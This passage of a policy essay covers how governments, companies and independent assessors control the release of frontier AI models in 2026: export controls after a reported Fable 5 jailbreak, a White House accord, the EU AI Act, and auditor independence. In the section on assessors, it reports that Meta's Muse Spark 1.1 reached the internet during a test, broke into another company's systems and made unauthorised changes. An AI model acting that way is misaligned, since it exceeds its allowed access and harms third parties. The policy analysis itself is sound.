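Anthropic's conduct only partly fits the marketing theory. It began selling the public a safeguarded version nine weeks after the first announcement and cut the price of the restricted version to about a third of the original. A company that wanted to profit from scarcity would have little reason to do either. OpenAI publicly objected when the government restricted access to one of its models, but a company that dislikes limits imposed by others can still welcome limits it controls.

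A model can be dangerous even if its developer welcomes the publicity from restricting it. The motive matters less if the developer lets outsiders test the model and publish the results, because they can then judge the danger without trusting the company.

### The government restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that told officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models to call "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Developers could let the government examine these models before release, but the order ruled out compulsory licensing.

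Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power, export controls. Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, had told senior officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were now subject to the controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons.

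American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered a French engineer in California as well as a company in Paris. Anthropic could not easily separate its American users from everyone else, so it switched both models off for all customers. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

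The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that officials most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to makers of computer chips, usually about specific customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls against a specific advanced AI model.

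Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was holding up legitimate defensive work. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on how to release future models. The department kept the right to restore the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

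OpenAI had a milder experience when it announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but offered it only to a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had requested this limit and that it had told officials who the partners were. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had individually approved about 20 partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and others, but it accepted the limit as the quickest way to a general release.

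The Commerce Department's testing centre examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

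The official was probably right about the law, since nobody has pointed to an order that bound OpenAI. But two weeks before OpenAI announced its limited release, the government had forced OpenAI's closest rival to withdraw its two best models, so a company in OpenAI's position would find it hard to treat a request as optional.

It is hard to tell whether the restrictions made anyone safer. The Commerce Department said a new evaluation of the risks justified lifting the controls on Anthropic. Anthropic may have fixed a serious problem in 18 days, or the problem may never have been serious, and the department has published too little for outsiders to tell which. The harm is clearer, because defenders lost access along with everyone else.

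### What companies now have to do before a release

Neither American nor European rules generally require a company to get permission before it releases an AI model.

In early August the White House showed leading companies a framework for voluntary reviews, which it did not plan to publish. Nolan reconstructed the main points from people who knew of it. A developer can hand over a closed model for up to 30 days before release if the model is among the most capable and poses a risk to national security. One source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. During the review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, which would reduce the advantage a company gets from using a model it withholds.

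On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
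- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord does not specify when a model is too dangerous to release or who could stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings to themselves, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord does cover models in training, so a company that honors it would have to check even a model it never intends to sell.

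The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level the leading models passed some time ago. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt a company from these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

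The company still makes the first decision, because it can put a model on the European market without waiting for approval. The Commission can step in afterwards, which works for a model the company runs as a service but not for open weights that people have already downloaded. The act's duties also apply mainly to models on the market, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

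### Governments as gatekeepers

Supporters of government control argue that only a government can bind every developer in its territory, including careless ones that would never make a voluntary promise. Voters can also remove a government, but not Anthropic's board.

Officials also have information that companies lack. They may know which foreign groups are trying to build a weapon, which public systems still have unfixed flaws, and what a hostile intelligence service has already stolen. Secret information can favour release as well as restriction. The bird flu board heard a classified briefing before it changed its mind and supported publication. The NSA's knowledge matters a great deal in cryptography research, though many cryptographers don't trust the agency to use it well.

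But secrecy weakens the argument from accountability, because voters cannot judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that wants stronger rules for AI, said of the August framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI instead of the "national security apparatus".

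A government can also use safety controls to punish a company it dislikes. In February, after a public dispute over military use of Claude, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When the Commerce Department singled out the same company four months later, some people suspected a political motive. The Just Security article doesn't endorse this suspicion, but points out that the department could end it by explaining the threat and saying whether other companies' models had the same weakness. Anthropic got a ban while OpenAI got a polite request. That difference fits a political motive, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 had not yet come out.

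The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, argues more broadly that restricted releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. The same administration that restricted Mythos had proposed cutting $700 million from the American cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The centre accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that other countries now know Washington can cut off their access overnight, and may turn to Chinese models instead.

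Small companies fear that government review will favour large ones. Only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the August framework, and the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the strongest models is secret. A company on that list can start improving its products weeks before a competitor that isn't. Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework. Their makers worry that customers will prefer a model with apparent government approval, though skipping the review also lets them release models faster.

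The evidence so far is mixed on whether controls favour incumbents. The June restrictions applied to the two market leaders, while smaller rivals could sell their models freely. A permanent system would be more likely to favour incumbents, because a large company can afford to keep engineers in Washington for weeks and a start-up cannot. The framework also leaves a security gap, since it omits the Chinese open-weight models that most worry American officials, though officials could not review those models before release without their makers' cooperation anyway.

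### Independent assessors

An independent assessor examines a model, including versions the public cannot use, but neither sells the model nor has the power to ban it. This separates judging how dangerous the model is from deciding what to do about it. A company has a commercial interest in how dangerous its model is judged to be, and a government may have a political one. An assessor with neither interest can produce findings that would be awkward for both to ignore.

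AISI's work on Mythos shows the benefit of independent assessment. AISI is part of the British government and has no authority over American companies, but its published tests gave outsiders better evidence of what the model could do than Anthropic's announcement had. The bird flu case suggests that assessors should start early. An assessor who sees a model during training can warn the company before it has spent the money and promised customers a release date, and can also examine how the company uses the model internally.

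Assessors can create risks themselves. Irregular, an outside testing company, set up the test environment wrongly for a hacking test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The model reached the internet, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Each organisation with access to a restricted model also adds a place from which someone could steal or misuse it.

The harder problem is that evaluators may depend on money from the companies they evaluate. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the American energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting. It approved misleading accounts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded by creating a body to inspect auditors and by forbidding them to sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The accord on AI has no such protections. A company that can choose and pay its evaluator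 and keep the report private can also replace the evaluator with a more agreeable one.

There is also a shortage of people and methods for evaluating models. Commenting on a proposed federal framework in June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said that a system of certified assessors and the necessary evaluation methods did not yet exist and would take several years to build. The institute feared that Congress would abolish state AI laws immediately and leave nothing in their place during that time.

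The companies that signed the accord promised to use outside evaluators anyway. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, according to Mascellino, so the first audits may begin before anyone has settled what to check. Early audits can still find obvious failures, such as a model that can reach the internet when its developer thinks it can't, but they will be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe enough to release.

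Assessors would be more useful if a public body assigned them to companies and if they could publish their conclusions without the company's consent, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If a danger mainly threatens a company's own customers, publishing a bad report may be enough, because those customers can leave. A model that could help someone start a pandemic threatens people who never chose to use it, so a government needs the power to stop its release, under published rules and with a right of appeal to a court.
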